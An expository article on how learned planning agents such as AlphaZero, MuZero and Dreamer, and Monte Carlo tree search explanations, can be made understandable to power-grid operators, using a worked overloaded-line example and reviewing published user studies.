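# Explaining the decisions of learned planning agents to human operators

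## What is a learned planning agent, and what does its operator need to know?

A learned planning agent is a trained computer system that selects actions by predicting their results. The best-known ones play board games, but researchers have also built them for video games, simulated robots and electricity grids. On a grid, the operator is the person responsible for the decision, and must accept, change or reject the agent's choice. Operators usually know the domain thoroughly but have no training in AI. To decide sensibly, they need to know something about why the agent made its choice.

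Most learned planning agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Research on explaining these agents is called explainable reinforcement learning. A related field, explainable planning, deals mostly with planners that use a hand-written model of the world. Both fields have useful ideas for the operator's problem, but neither fits it exactly.

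### One overloaded power line

A transmission line overheats if it carries too much power. In the simulator described in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022), a line may exceed its limit for a few time steps before it disconnects automatically. A severe overload disconnects it at once, and other lines often fail in turn. Operators can prevent this by changing how much power the generators feed in, but this is expensive because it overrides deliveries already agreed. They can also reroute power by switching connections inside a substation. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) explains that switching is cheap because it uses circuit breakers that the grid already has, which often withstand tens of thousands of operations.

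Suppose a line will be overloaded in an hour and the agent has three options. The probabilities and costs here are made up, and the costs are in arbitrary units.

| Action | Certain cost | Risk | Expected cost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch a substation | 2 | 5% chance of a second overload costing 300 more | 2 + 0.05 × 300 = 17 | 302 |
| Cut a generator | 40 | none | 40 | 40 |
| Wait | 0 | 30% chance of an emergency costing 200 | 0.30 × 200 = 60 | 200 |

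An agent that minimises expected cost will switch the substation.

The standard terms, set out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), apply directly to this example. The state, *s*, is the current situation, here the line loads, generator output, breaker positions and forecasts. The agent takes an action, *a*, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with some probability. Its policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Value is the total future reward the agent estimates it will get, either from a state, V(s), or from taking a particular action in that state and following the policy afterwards, Q(s, a). If reward is negative cost, Q is −17 for switching, −40 for cutting the generator and −60 for waiting, so the policy picks switching, which has the highest value.

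In many agents, the 5% and the 30% come from a world model, the part that predicts the next state and reward after an action. A rollout is one simulated run through this model. For example, the agent switches the substation, the load falls, evening demand rises, and a second line either overloads or stays within its limit. If the simulation uses the model's 5%, about five rollouts in a hundred will end badly.

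The reward used to train a real agent doesn't always include costs. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compares six reward functions for agents trained on a simulated grid of 14 substations. The best one was binary and rewarded the agent only for keeping the grid running. With it, the agent did so for an average of 98.43% of the 8,064 time steps, compared with 92.83% with the reward from an earlier design and 10.5% when doing nothing. But because that reward doesn't include money, an operator couldn't tell from the agent's values how much a switch saves.

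### How AlphaZero, MuZero and Dreamer plan

AlphaZero plans with rules it has from the start. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), who introduced it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of the game and nothing else about how to play. For each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which goes roughly like this:

1. A neural network takes the current position and returns a probability for each legal move, plus one number estimating how the game will end.
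2. The program simulates a line of play. At each position it favours moves that it has tried seldom, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to good values so far.
3. When the line reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the program averages the result into every move along the path.
4. After many such simulations, the program plays the move it visited most, or samples a move in proportion to the visits.

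Training then pushes the network's move probabilities towards the visit counts and its value estimate towards the result of the game, so each round of search improves the network's predictions for the next.

Dorfer's team applied this method to a 118-substation grid. In the search tree, which records the options the agent considered, the nodes became grid states and the edges became switching actions. Their agent won a 2022 competition in grid control and cut the average amount of generator adjustment by 60%. Knowing the rules helps less on a grid than in chess, because the physics of power flow is known but tomorrow's wind and demand are only forecast. Dorfer and colleagues note that the accuracy of the agent's simulations varies accordingly. They also changed how the agent makes its final choice. AlphaZero uses visit counts, but their agent takes the action whose branch keeps the grid running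 longest. An operator who assumed that it also used visit counts would misunderstand why it chose an action.

AlphaZero's decisions are hard to follow partly because it considers so many positions. It searched 80,000 chess positions a second, which is few for a chess program (Stockfish, the champion it beat, searched 70 million) but far too many for a person to review. When a branch of the search stops before the end of the game, the neural network's evaluation of the last position is a number without an explanation.

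MuZero does the same kind of search without being given the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the simulator with three learned functions. The first turns the observations so far into a hidden state, a block of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action and produces an immediate reward and a new hidden state. The third produces move probabilities and a value from any hidden state. The search grows its tree by applying the second function repeatedly.

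Training requires only that the hidden state yield good predictions of reward, value and policy. MuZero's designers write that it has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". A MuZero for the power line could simulate switching the substation and produce a hidden state with a value near −17, but nothing in training would require that state to record the load on any particular line. If the operator asks which line would overload next, the hidden state may not contain the answer. Researchers can train an extra network to turn hidden states back into pictures, but in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) the pictures degraded as the simulation ran further ahead, even though the agent still played well.

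Dreamer does its planning earlier, during training. The version in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) has three networks: a world model, a critic that estimates value, and an actor that chooses actions. During training, the actor and the world model start from a recorded moment and generate an imagined 16-step rollout. The critic estimates the reward beyond those steps, and the actor shifts towards actions that turned out better than expected. When the trained agent acts, it encodes what it observes and samples an action from the actor "without lookahead planning", so it produces no search tree.

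Dreamer's successor, Dreamer 4, improves its policy entirely inside the world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) decodes the imagined training sequences into video, which can make Dreamer look like the easiest of these agents to explain. An operator might welcome a video of the next hour on her grid, but if the agent generates it after choosing, it shows what the world model predicts will follow the choice, not anything the agent used to choose. A smaller problem is that the 2023 critic estimates a whole distribution of returns, but training uses only the average. For the switch, that distribution would have a tall spike at −2 and a small one at −302, and the operator may care a great deal about the small one.

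These categories overlap. MuZero played Atari games well with a single simulation per move, which amounts to following its policy network directly. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search. Some networks may plan inside their layers, with no search visible from outside.

### What the operator asks

For the power line, an operator's questions come down to five.

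- Why this action? Because switching has the lowest expected cost, at 17.
- Why not that one? The operator would have cut the generator. A contrastive explanation sets the two side by side: 17 against 40, and where the difference comes from.
- What happens next? Which lines pick up the rerouted power, and when a second overload would show itself if it came.
- What if conditions change? Switching beats cutting the generator until the chance of a second overload passes about 12.7%, where 2 + 300p reaches 40. Waiting becomes the best option if the chance of an emergency drops below 8.5%.
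- When will it fail? Perhaps in a storm unlike anything in the training data, where the 5% means little.

*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) gives a similar list of questions: why did you do that, why not something else, why is your way cheaper or safer, why can't you do that, why replan now, and why not replan now. It points out that a "why" question is often really a "why not" question, since the person asking already has another action in mind. It also insists on making clear which measure is used to compare plans. An operator whose main fear is a blackout may compare worst cases, where cutting the generator looks much better, at 40 against 302. Neither she nor the agent has made a mistake, and the useful explanation is that the agent minimises the average rather than the worst case.

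The fifth question has no direct counterpart on their list, probably because their planners work from a model people wrote, which an expert can at least read and dispute. A learned world model can be wrong about situations nobody has checked.

Answering "Why not that one?" requires a counterfactual, a description of what would have happened had the agent chosen differently. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adds that both simulated futures must share the same hidden background. If the agent simulates the switch on a mild evening and the generator cut in a heat wave, the difference between the outcomes will mostly come from the weather. For the question about changed conditions, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, trained a model that takes the action a user expected and predicts what the world would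 have had to look like for the agent to prefer it. Showing people these predictions significantly improved their understanding of the policy.

### Why a heat map is not enough

Much of the existing research seems poorly matched to the needs of a planning agent's operator, since most of her questions concern the future or the options the agent did not choose. Saulières classifies more than 250 papers, up to 2024, by what they explain and how. Some 176 works explain a policy as a whole, for instance by building it as a readable decision tree. Another 90 explain a single action, and only 13 explain a sequence of actions. Among the explanations of single actions, 54 works identify the features of the current state that mattered, and 31 show what the agent expected to happen.

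The most common way of showing which features mattered is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the agent's input. In the power line example, it would highlight the overloaded line and the substation beside it. The operator would learn that these inputs influenced the output, but the map would presumably highlight them even if the agent had cut the generator instead. It doesn't show the 17, the 40, the second overload, or what would change the agent's choice. It might still be useful for exposing a gross fault, such as an agent that ignores the overloaded line.

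A planner may also act because of conditions expected hours later. Fox and her co-authors mention an electricity planner that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to keep supply within thermal limits at the evening peak, when demand would be too high to rearrange anything. A heat map of the afternoon's inputs would not show that chain of events.

Even the limited information in a heat map needs checking. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied an agent playing Breakout, a game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. The map highlighted a gap in the wall, which fits the common belief that such agents learn to aim through tunnels. But when the researchers mirrored the wall, the highlight did not follow the gap. They also collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that were based on heat maps, and found further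 experimental evidence for three of them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers still typically make maps for a few state-action pairs and judge them by eye.

### Explaining the plan, and explaining the choice

Fox and colleagues distinguish making sense of a plan from explaining why the planner chose it. The statement "Opening this connection moves power to the northern line, which has room until eight o'clock" helps an operator make sense of the plan, but it would be just as true if a human colleague had proposed the switch. An explanation of why the agent chose the plan must cover which alternatives it evaluated, what it predicted for each, and how it compared them.

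Which of the two an operator needs is debatable. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) argues that displays of the search tree mainly help people who debug the algorithm, and that end users are better served by explanations drawn from the model of the problem, whatever algorithm produced the plan. A good explanation lets the user verify that an alternative plan fails or is no better. This advice is sensible when the user can read the model. MuZero plans with hidden states that users can't read, so its operator may have to settle for an explanation that someone reconstructed from outside the system.

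Such an account can go wrong in two separate ways. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the process that produced the decision (Saulières lists it as "fidelity" among the measures of quality). Model accuracy is how well the agent's predictions match what happens in the world. Suppose the agent reports that it switched because it put the chance of a second overload at 5%, and it did use that figure. The explanation is faithful even if the true chance is 20%, in which case switching has an expected cost of 62 and is the worst of the three options. Conversely, an explanation about thermal limits may get the physics right but have no connection to how the network made its choice.

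*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) argues that operators must be able to audit what grid agents recommend. Few have had the chance, since AI-based decision support is still at an early stage in grid control rooms, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). An audit is useful if it helps the operator avoid two opposite errors. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, such as approving the switch on a 5% estimate when the real risk is 20%. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, such as cutting the generator when the 5% estimate was sound, and paying 23 more than necessary on average. A single outcome can't show which error, if any, the operator made. Even if the 5% estimate is accurate, one approved switch in twenty will end in a second overload, although approving was the right decision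 on expected cost every time.

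## Can the agent's search tree explain its choice?

When an agent such as AlphaZero picks an action, its search tree records every option the agent tried, how often it tried each one, and how good the results looked. This record is about as faithful as an explanation can be, because the agent used those numbers to choose. But it can still be useless to an operator. The tree may hold thousands of states, its numbers are easy to misread, and it contains the least evidence about the options the agent rejected, which are usually the ones an operator wants to ask about.

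### How the search builds its tree

Monte Carlo tree search adds roughly one node to the tree per simulation. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, divide a simulation into four steps: select a path through the tree, expand it by one new state, evaluate that state with the network, and back up the result along the path. AlphaZero ran 800 of these simulations per move during training, according to Silver and colleagues. To select a path, the program takes the action with the highest score at each node:

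score = Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the simulations that took this action, and P is the probability the network gave the action before any search (its prior). N is the number of visits to the current node, n is the number of times the search took this action from that node, and c is a constant that the designers set. The term after Q is an exploration bonus that shrinks each time the search takes the action. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) traces the rule to work by Rosin in 2011, which Silver's group later refined.

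Suppose the agent has run 100 simulations for the overloaded power line. It can switch a substation, cut a generator or wait. Each value below is the expected cost divided by −100, the visits and priors are made up, c is 1, and √N is 10.

| Action | Visits (n) | Average value (Q) | Prior (P) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch a substation | 70 | −0.17 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 10 / 71 = 0.04 | −0.13 |
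| Cut a generator | 22 | −0.40 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 10 / 23 = 0.17 | −0.23 |
| Wait | 8 | −0.60 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 10 / 9 = 0.33 | −0.27 |

Simulation 101 therefore tries switching. Suppose it follows the switch through to the evening peak, adds a state in which every line holds, and returns a total value of −0.10. The program averages in this value, which raises Q for switching from −0.170 to −0.169. If the simulation had instead ended in a second overload, with a total value of −3.02, Q would have dropped to −0.21, and switching would still have had the highest score.

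If the values stayed as they are in the table, roughly the next ninety simulations would all go to switching, and then one would go to waiting, the worst of the three options. Waiting would get that simulation only because its bonus increases as N grows while its own count stays at 8, eventually giving it the highest score.

### Why visit counts mislead

AlphaZero plays the action with the most visits, so an obvious option is to show the operator each action's share of the visits, as "switch 70%, cut the generator 22%, wait 8%". These percentages are shares of computing effort, but she would probably read them as meaning that the agent is 70% sure, or that switching works 70% of the time. If the agent ran 10,000 simulations and the values came out the same, switching would get nearly 98% of the visits, because under the selection formula visits to worse options grow only with the square root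 of N. The agent would look far more confident even though its estimates of the three options hadn't changed. The counts also depend on the network's prior, and cutting the generator has 22 visits partly because its prior was the highest.

Showing the values without the counts is no better. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that explains its moves in Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games. In one position of Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the agent had 221 moves available. Its explanation listed 89 of them as a "highly likely win", yet the agent played a move with an estimated win probability of 54.91% when the highest estimate among the alternatives was 100%.

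The search had almost certainly made few visits to those 89 moves. It ran 4,671 simulations, 1,111 of them through the chosen move, which leaves an average of 16 for each of the others. A move simulated only five times has a perfect record if it wins all five. According to the explanation, the agent hadn't chosen by win probability, and another statistic had influenced the result. This describes the algorithm fairly, but a player who believed that all 89 moves were likely wins would still be badly misinformed.

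There is also too little evidence to answer the operator's question "why not wait?", since the −0.60 is based on only eight simulations. If each one simply ran the model forward with its 30% chance of an emergency, there would be a 6% chance that none of the eight ended in an emergency, so waiting would appear to carry no loss. There would be a 19% chance that four or more did, so the loss would appear to be at least 100.

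An agent that evaluates states with a network has less of this noise, but after only a few visits its estimates mostly repeat the network's errors. Tamassia and Böhmer give the example of an agent bumping into a closed door that was open during training. Each bump lowers the estimated value only slightly, so the search needs a great many bumps before the estimate reflects the change. A grid agent that always trained with a particular line in service could presumably have the same problem when that line is out for maintenance.

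Sometimes the tree contains nothing about an option. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained one version of MuZero on the video game Ms. Pac-Man with six simulations per move, too few to try every action, and it still learned an effective policy. So an agent can play well even if its tree lacks the information needed to answer questions about every alternative. *Exploring Explainable Multi-player MCTS-minimax Hybrids in Board Game Using Process Mining* (2025) points out that such a selective tree can also cause an agent to miss crucial moves and fall into traps.

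Standard programs start a new tree after every real action, so an operator who asks about a decision an hour later can't consult the tree behind it unless someone saved it.

### Five insiders and 13 lost games

In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) were among the first to study whether people can find an agent's mistakes by reading its search tree. They had found no earlier principled study of search trees as explanations.

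The researchers used Tug of War, a two-player game their lab built with the StarCraft 2 engine. The map has two lanes, each with a base at both ends. Every 30 seconds, each player buys buildings that produce soldiers, who march down the lane and attack whatever they meet. There are three types of soldier, and each beats one of the others and loses to the third. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins.

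The agent had learned to predict the state of the game 30 seconds later, to rank actions, and to estimate its chance of winning. It searched exactly two turns ahead, assuming that both sides would play their best moves, and didn't use Monte Carlo tree search. It considered 20 of its own actions and 10 of the opponent's on the first turn, then 5 and 3 on the second, which makes up to 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 sequences of moves per decision. Each predicted state consisted of things a player would recognise, such as the health of the bases, the number of buildings, and how many soldiers stood in each quarter of a lane.

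Three of the system's main developers and two of its designers then spent about four hours looking for faults in 13 games that the agent had lost. The interface showed them the best line of play first and let them open up others. They couldn't read everything, so they went to the moments just before the estimated chance of winning collapsed, and to those where the estimates varied a lot between actions. (Early decisions were a waste of time, because nearly every action had the same estimate.) They found several kinds of error:

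- A damaged base regained health from one predicted turn to the next, which the rules don't allow.
- The opponent had two soldiers of a type that it had no building to produce.
- Two options left the bottom lane untouched by either player, but the predicted number of soldiers there differed.
- The agent predicted the loss of its own base, which ends the game, then simulated another turn and gave itself some chance of winning.
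- Two nearly identical lines of play ended in predictions that different enemy bases would fall.

The first error is easy to state as a rule, so the team wrote a script to look for it in every tree from six lost games. In four of the six, the agent predicted at its last decision before losing that a base would regain health. Some of the predicted rises were over 10%.

The script is probably the most useful part of the study for people outside it, because it turns a fault that took experts hours to find into a test that a computer can run on any number of trees. Power grids have rules just as firm as the one about bases. For example, a predicted state in which current flows through an open breaker must be wrong, and people can check for it without understanding the search.

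The rest is harder to generalise. The five people had built the agent and had four hours, while an operator with an overloaded line may have minutes. Nobody attempted the same task without the tree, so it is unclear how much the tree helped. The team looked only at lost games, and without a count of the same errors in won games, there is no evidence that the errors caused the losses. It is also unknown how many faults they missed. Lam and colleagues chose experts deliberately, as the most likely first users of such a tool, and they compare reading these trees without guidance to looking for a needle in a haystack. They also say that the method depends on states people can interpret, so it would not work on MuZero's raw hidden states.

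### Showing less of the tree

Most proposals for explaining a search start by selecting a small part of it to show. In *Towards Explainable MCTS*, Baier and Kaisers (2020) do this for two board games, Connect Four and Breakthrough. Their program shows the main line, which is the most likely sequence of moves according to the search, with a few alternatives at each step. It then summarises all the simulations that pass through a move by how often they reached outcomes that matter to a player, such as the loss of a particular piece.

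The main line suits board games better than it suits a grid. In chess the danger is the opponent's best reply, and the main line includes that reply. With the power line, the danger in switching is a 5% chance of a second overload, so in the most likely future the load falls, the evening peak passes and nothing goes wrong. An operator who saw only the main line would miss the one good reason to hesitate. She also needs the summary, where she can see, for instance, that a second line overloaded in 4 of the 70 simulations. The search sends more simulations down branches that look good, so this fraction depends partly on where the search went and isn't quite a probability.

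In games, a proof can sometimes explain a move without the operator having to read a whole branch of the tree. Kowalski's agent reports a proven win or loss when the search has followed a move to an end that the other player can't avoid. The averages can be misleading in such cases. In a Connect Four position, one move had a mildly favourable average of 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1, after five simulations, although it was a proven loss. A move in Breakthrough that led to a proven win in two turns averaged only 0.46 over 204 simulations. "This wins in two turns" is a better explanation than either number. But such a proof needs exact rules and a definite end. A grid that depends on tomorrow's wind has neither, so a proof about the power line would hold only inside the agent's model.

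*Explainable Search* (Sironi, Wilbik and Winands, 2023) offers evidence on what a shortened explanation should contain. In the study, 22 people, most of them AI experts new to the game, rated explanations of moves in SameGame, a puzzle about clearing coloured blocks. The explanation they found least useful (2.05 out of 5) gave only the best score the move could lead to and the number of times the search had evaluated it, which in one example was 3,307,849. The one they rated highest (4.00) compared the move with its alternatives, both by score and by what happened to the blocks.

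But the researchers also included a fake explanation that gave bad reasons for the recommended move and good reasons for the rejected one. Participants rated it 3.45 for usefulness, higher than every explanation made of search statistics alone. Sironi and colleagues suspect that its length made it look thorough and kept people from checking it. The exact scores don't mean much with 22 participants, but if people rate a deliberately backwards explanation fairly well, their ratings can't be used to decide which explanations to trust.

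### Putting a question to the tree

An operator who is worried about one particular thing would rather have it checked than read a summary. An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, built a system that does this for dispatchers who assign passengers to vehicles. The dispatcher fills in a template, such as whether a certain passenger will arrive late. The program turns the question into a formula in computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures. In this language A means "in every branch", E "in at least one branch", G "at every point" and F "at some point". So

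AG(estimated arrival ≤ latest acceptable arrival)

means that in every simulated future, at every point, the passenger is on schedule. The program goes through the tree, flags each state that breaks the formula, and records by how much. A second template turns the results into sentences. In the example from the paper, the search had simulated about 150 scenarios, and the passenger was late in about 10% of them. The delay was between 19 and 27 minutes, mainly because the vehicle had about four other stops to make first.

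For the power line, the operator could ask whether every line stays within its limit after the switch. The strict answer is no, because a single simulated overload makes an AG formula false. She can instead use the number and size of the violations, which the program also reports.

The explanation depends on translating the question into the right formula. An and colleagues give two formulas for whether the passenger will be late. One is the formula above, which fails if she is late in any future. The other is AG(estimated arrival > allowed time), which holds only if she is late in all of them. If she is late in 10% of futures, both formulas are false, but "false" means "yes, she may be late" for the first and "no, she won't always be late" for the second. A dispatcher who never sees the formula couldn't tell which one the program had checked.

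The system also gathers more evidence about rejected options when needed. If someone asks about a vehicle that the search barely explored, the system resumes the search from that branch before answering.

An and colleagues had 82 people rate the written answers, a map of the vehicles, and a drawing of the search tree with its scores. The written answers scored highest on all four measures, including understandability and reliability. The drawing scored lower than the map on understandability and satisfaction, even though about 60% of the participants knew at least the basics of Monte Carlo tree search, and their understanding of the drawing didn't noticeably improve with practice. This is decent evidence against showing people raw trees, but weaker evidence for the written answers, because participants gave the same kind of ratings that SameGame players gave to a fake explanation, and nobody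 had to catch a bad assignment.

Templates restrict what people can ask, so An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, added a language model that lets users ask questions in their own words. The model sorts each question into one of 26 types and writes the matching logical expression. Ordinary code then computes the answer from the tree by reading a single node, averaging over many, or comparing two branches, and the model puts the result into words. On 620 test questions, an automatic measure of factual consistency rose from 25.77% for Llama 3.1 on its own to 67.88% with the framework. For OpenAI's GPT models it rose from 42.31% to 72.12%, which means more than a quarter of the answers still failed the measure.

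Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (May 2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, dropped the logic. They argue that experts have to redesign the question types, variables and scoring functions for each new problem, and sometimes after a small change to an old one. In their system, a language model identifies which state, action or path the question concerns. If the saved tree doesn't contain enough evidence, the search resumes from the relevant node. The model then writes an answer from the visit counts, values and estimated risks.

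The researchers tested it on FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent must avoid holes while crossing slippery ice that sometimes sends it in an unintended direction. Of 21 questions they wrote themselves, the model identified the right state in 20 and the right action in 15, or 71.4%. Mistakes about the action are serious because the system then explains the wrong branch. An operator could ask about cutting the generator and receive a fluent explanation of waiting. The step that decides whether the tree holds enough evidence was right all 21 times, but it uses hand-written rules with a person in the loop, so this result doesn't measure the language model's ability.

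Lu and colleagues checked whether each finished answer mentioned the evidence it needed, such as the chosen action and the risks. Fifteen of the 21 answers passed every check. The detailed results are not fully reliable, since the paper's text lists 15 answers as naming the agent's action correctly and its table lists 16. Lu and colleagues did not run a user study.

The one answer that Lu and colleagues print in full contains a contradiction that a check of this kind can miss. It explains why the agent moved left, but it gives two different risks for moving down. It first says that the agent rejected "down" because of its high risk, 34.1%, then a few lines later gives that risk as 78.4%. Moving left had a risk of 58.4%, so if the first figure were right, "down" would have been safer and the stated reason would be wrong. Lu and colleagues criticise the answer for being long and for leaving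 out some of the available actions, but they don't mention the contradiction.

A keyword check can't catch an answer that gives two incompatible risks, because it tests only whether the answer mentions the risk. The model they used, Llama 3.3, is far behind the best models of late 2026, which would presumably make fewer such errors, but the check would still miss those that remained. A program could easily compare every number in an answer with the saved tree, which would be more useful. The older template systems avoid much of the problem by copying the numbers from the tree.

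### Developers get more from a tree than operators do

Chakraborti and his co-authors would leave raw search trees to people debugging the algorithm and give users explanations drawn from the problem itself. The evidence mostly supports this view. The only people known to have found real faults by reading trees were developers and designers, and participants in An's study preferred almost any alternative to a drawing of the search.

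But Baier and Kaisers have a good objection. This kind of search rarely has time to find the best action, and two runs on the same problem can build different trees and settle on different actions. An explanation based only on the physics of the grid can't account for that. If the agent chose to switch after simulating waiting eight times, the operator should know that number, even if she never sees any of the tree.

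The operator may get more out of the tree by steering the search than by studying the tree. Baier and Kaisers let a player tell their program to search a neglected move further, or to search again assuming a certain reply from the opponent, and then see whether the recommendation changes. On a grid, the operator could ask for another thousand simulations of waiting, or for a new search with the northern line out of service because she knows a crew is working on it. They haven't tested this with users, but it lets the operator use knowledge that the agent lacks.

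None of this explains the numbers at the ends of the branches. A neural network produces the value of each final state, the world model produces the 5%, and the tree records only where the calculation used them.

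## How can an agent answer "why not the other action?"

The agent recommends switching the substation, but the operator would have cut the generator. When she asks why it didn't recommend that, the agent could tell her that cutting the generator would lead to a worse result, that it would have cut the generator if the grid had been in a different state, or that she is mistaken about something on the grid. Researchers have built systems that give each answer, mostly for simulated robots and small games. How much each answer helps depends a good deal on whether the agent is right.

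### Comparing where the two actions lead

An agent that can predict the results of the action it chose can usually also predict the results of the action the operator asks about. If it has a search tree, it can extend the branch for that action. Otherwise it can run rollouts of both actions and compare the outcomes. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, describe how to do this for any reinforcement learning agent that has or can learn a model of how one state leads to the next. They call the behaviour the user asks about the foil.

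The difficult part is deciding what the agent does after the operator's action. If the program makes the agent follow her request rigidly for the rest of the simulation, the foil will look worse than it should. Van der Waa's team instead adds a bonus to the value of the actions she asked about:

Q_foil(s, a) = Q(s, a) + bonus(s, a)

In the power line example, Q is −17 for switching and −40 for cutting the generator, so the bonus must be more than 23. With a bonus of 25, cutting the generator has a value of −15 and the agent chooses it. The bonus shrinks as the simulation moves into states less like the current one, so by the evening peak the agent is following its own policy again. (The formula printed for the bonus appears to subtract two rewards in the wrong order, which would discourage the requested action, but the text makes the intention clear.)

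The program then simulates both policies. Classifiers translate the simulated states into terms a user knows, which on a grid might include "second line overloaded". The explanation lists the outcomes that differ between the two policies.

Simulating only the most probable path would hide the risk of a second overload, just as showing only the main line of a search tree does, and switching would appear to save 38. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that a program could keep the probabilities of all the next states instead. Random rollouts would also reveal the risk, but only if there are enough of them, since 20 rollouts have a 36% chance of containing no second overload at all. A complete comparison looks like this:

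| | No second overload (95%) | Second overload (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of switching | 2 | 302 | 17 |
| Cost of cutting the generator | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Saved by switching | 38 | −262 | 23 |

A cautious operator can understand this table and still want to cut the generator. The agent assigns a cost of 300 to a second overload. If she thinks the real cost is above 760, perhaps because the second line supplies a hospital, then cutting the generator has the lower cost even on average, since 2 + 0.05 × 760 = 40.

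Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, designed explanations for this kind of disagreement. In their example, a robot crosses a building using a planner that minimises a weighted sum of travel time, collisions and intrusion on people. To explain a route, the program takes each concern in turn and looks for the best route that does noticeably better on it. It then fills in a template saying what the other route would improve, what it would worsen, and that the agent judged the tradeoff not worthwhile. For instance, the robot might reject a route that is 5 minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions is 0.4 higher. For the power line, the explanation would be that cutting the generator removes a 5% risk of losing 300 but costs 38 more for certain, and that the agent doesn't consider this worthwhile.

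They tested the explanations on 99 people recruited online. Each person received a price list, with entries such as one dollar per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. In half the scenarios, the robot had planned with different priorities. Everyone saw the route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and 50 also saw the comparisons with other routes.

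The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times higher with the comparisons (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). The paper's discussion turns this into being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates the effect because odds are not probabilities. The coefficients of its regression imply roughly these rates for a typical participant:

| | Without comparisons | With comparisons |
|---|---|---|
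| Robot had the same priorities | 68% correct | 89% correct |
| Robot had different priorities | 44% correct | 75% correct |

The comparisons helped a lot, especially when the robot's priorities were wrong for the user. Without the comparisons, people in that situation did slightly worse than chance. Even with them, about a quarter of the judgements were wrong, and people were just as confident as when the robot shared their priorities. Real operators don't have a price list, so they would probably find the task harder.

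Van der Waa's study provides less evidence because it didn't measure what people understood. Its 82 participants chose which of two explanations helped them more, and they tended to prefer explanations of the agent's strategy to explanations of a single action. Comparisons also aren't always easier to follow. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) described a maze agent's whole policy either in full or by its differences from a policy people had memorised. The full description generally worked better when both descriptions were the same length.

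### Simulating the alternative the operator meant

An operator's question usually names one action, but she has a whole plan in mind. Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, show how easily a planner can include the action and miss the point. In their example, two packages have to go to different places, and the planner uses two trucks. The user would like to keep one truck in reserve, so she asks why it didn't load both packages into the first truck. They tried several ways of making the planner include her action:

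- Plan again from the start, with her action as a requirement. The planner swapped the packages between the trucks and still used both. Requiring the action within a certain time window gave the same plan.
- Carry out her action at the point where she suggested it, then plan from there. This used one truck. But in a version of the problem where one driver started far away, he still made the long walk to the trucks although nobody needed him, so her idea looked much slower than it was.
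- Plan the part before her action and the part after it separately. This used one truck and left out the walk.

The last method isn't reliable either, because replanning the earlier part can change the circumstances that the operator's suggestion depended on. Borgo and his co-authors leave identifying those circumstances to future work. A grid planner could make similar mistakes, such as cutting the generator and restoring it one step later, which would satisfy the request without explaining anything to the operator. The program by Borgo and his co-authors can't undo the suggested action when it plans the steps that follow.

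Sometimes the operator's alternative is better. Borgo and colleagues point out that planners can't be expected to find the best plan when a problem involves timing and continuous quantities, so an expert's suggestion may improve the plan. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the user adds constraints one at a time, sees the resulting plan each time, and may become convinced that her own plan is better than any the planner produces.

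But this works only if the agent's model is accurate enough to show that the operator's plan is better. If the model puts the chance of a second overload at 5% when it is really 20%, the comparison will still be 17 against 40, because both simulated futures come from that model. The comparison does help an operator who disagrees only about how bad an overload is, because it shows her which trade-off to reject.

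### Showing when the agent would have agreed

The agent can also describe a situation in which it would have done what the operator expected. For a simple agent, this may be a threshold. For example, it would have cut the generator if the chance of a second overload had been above 12.7%. A situation that is both realistic and informative is much harder to find when the input is an image or thousands of measurements.

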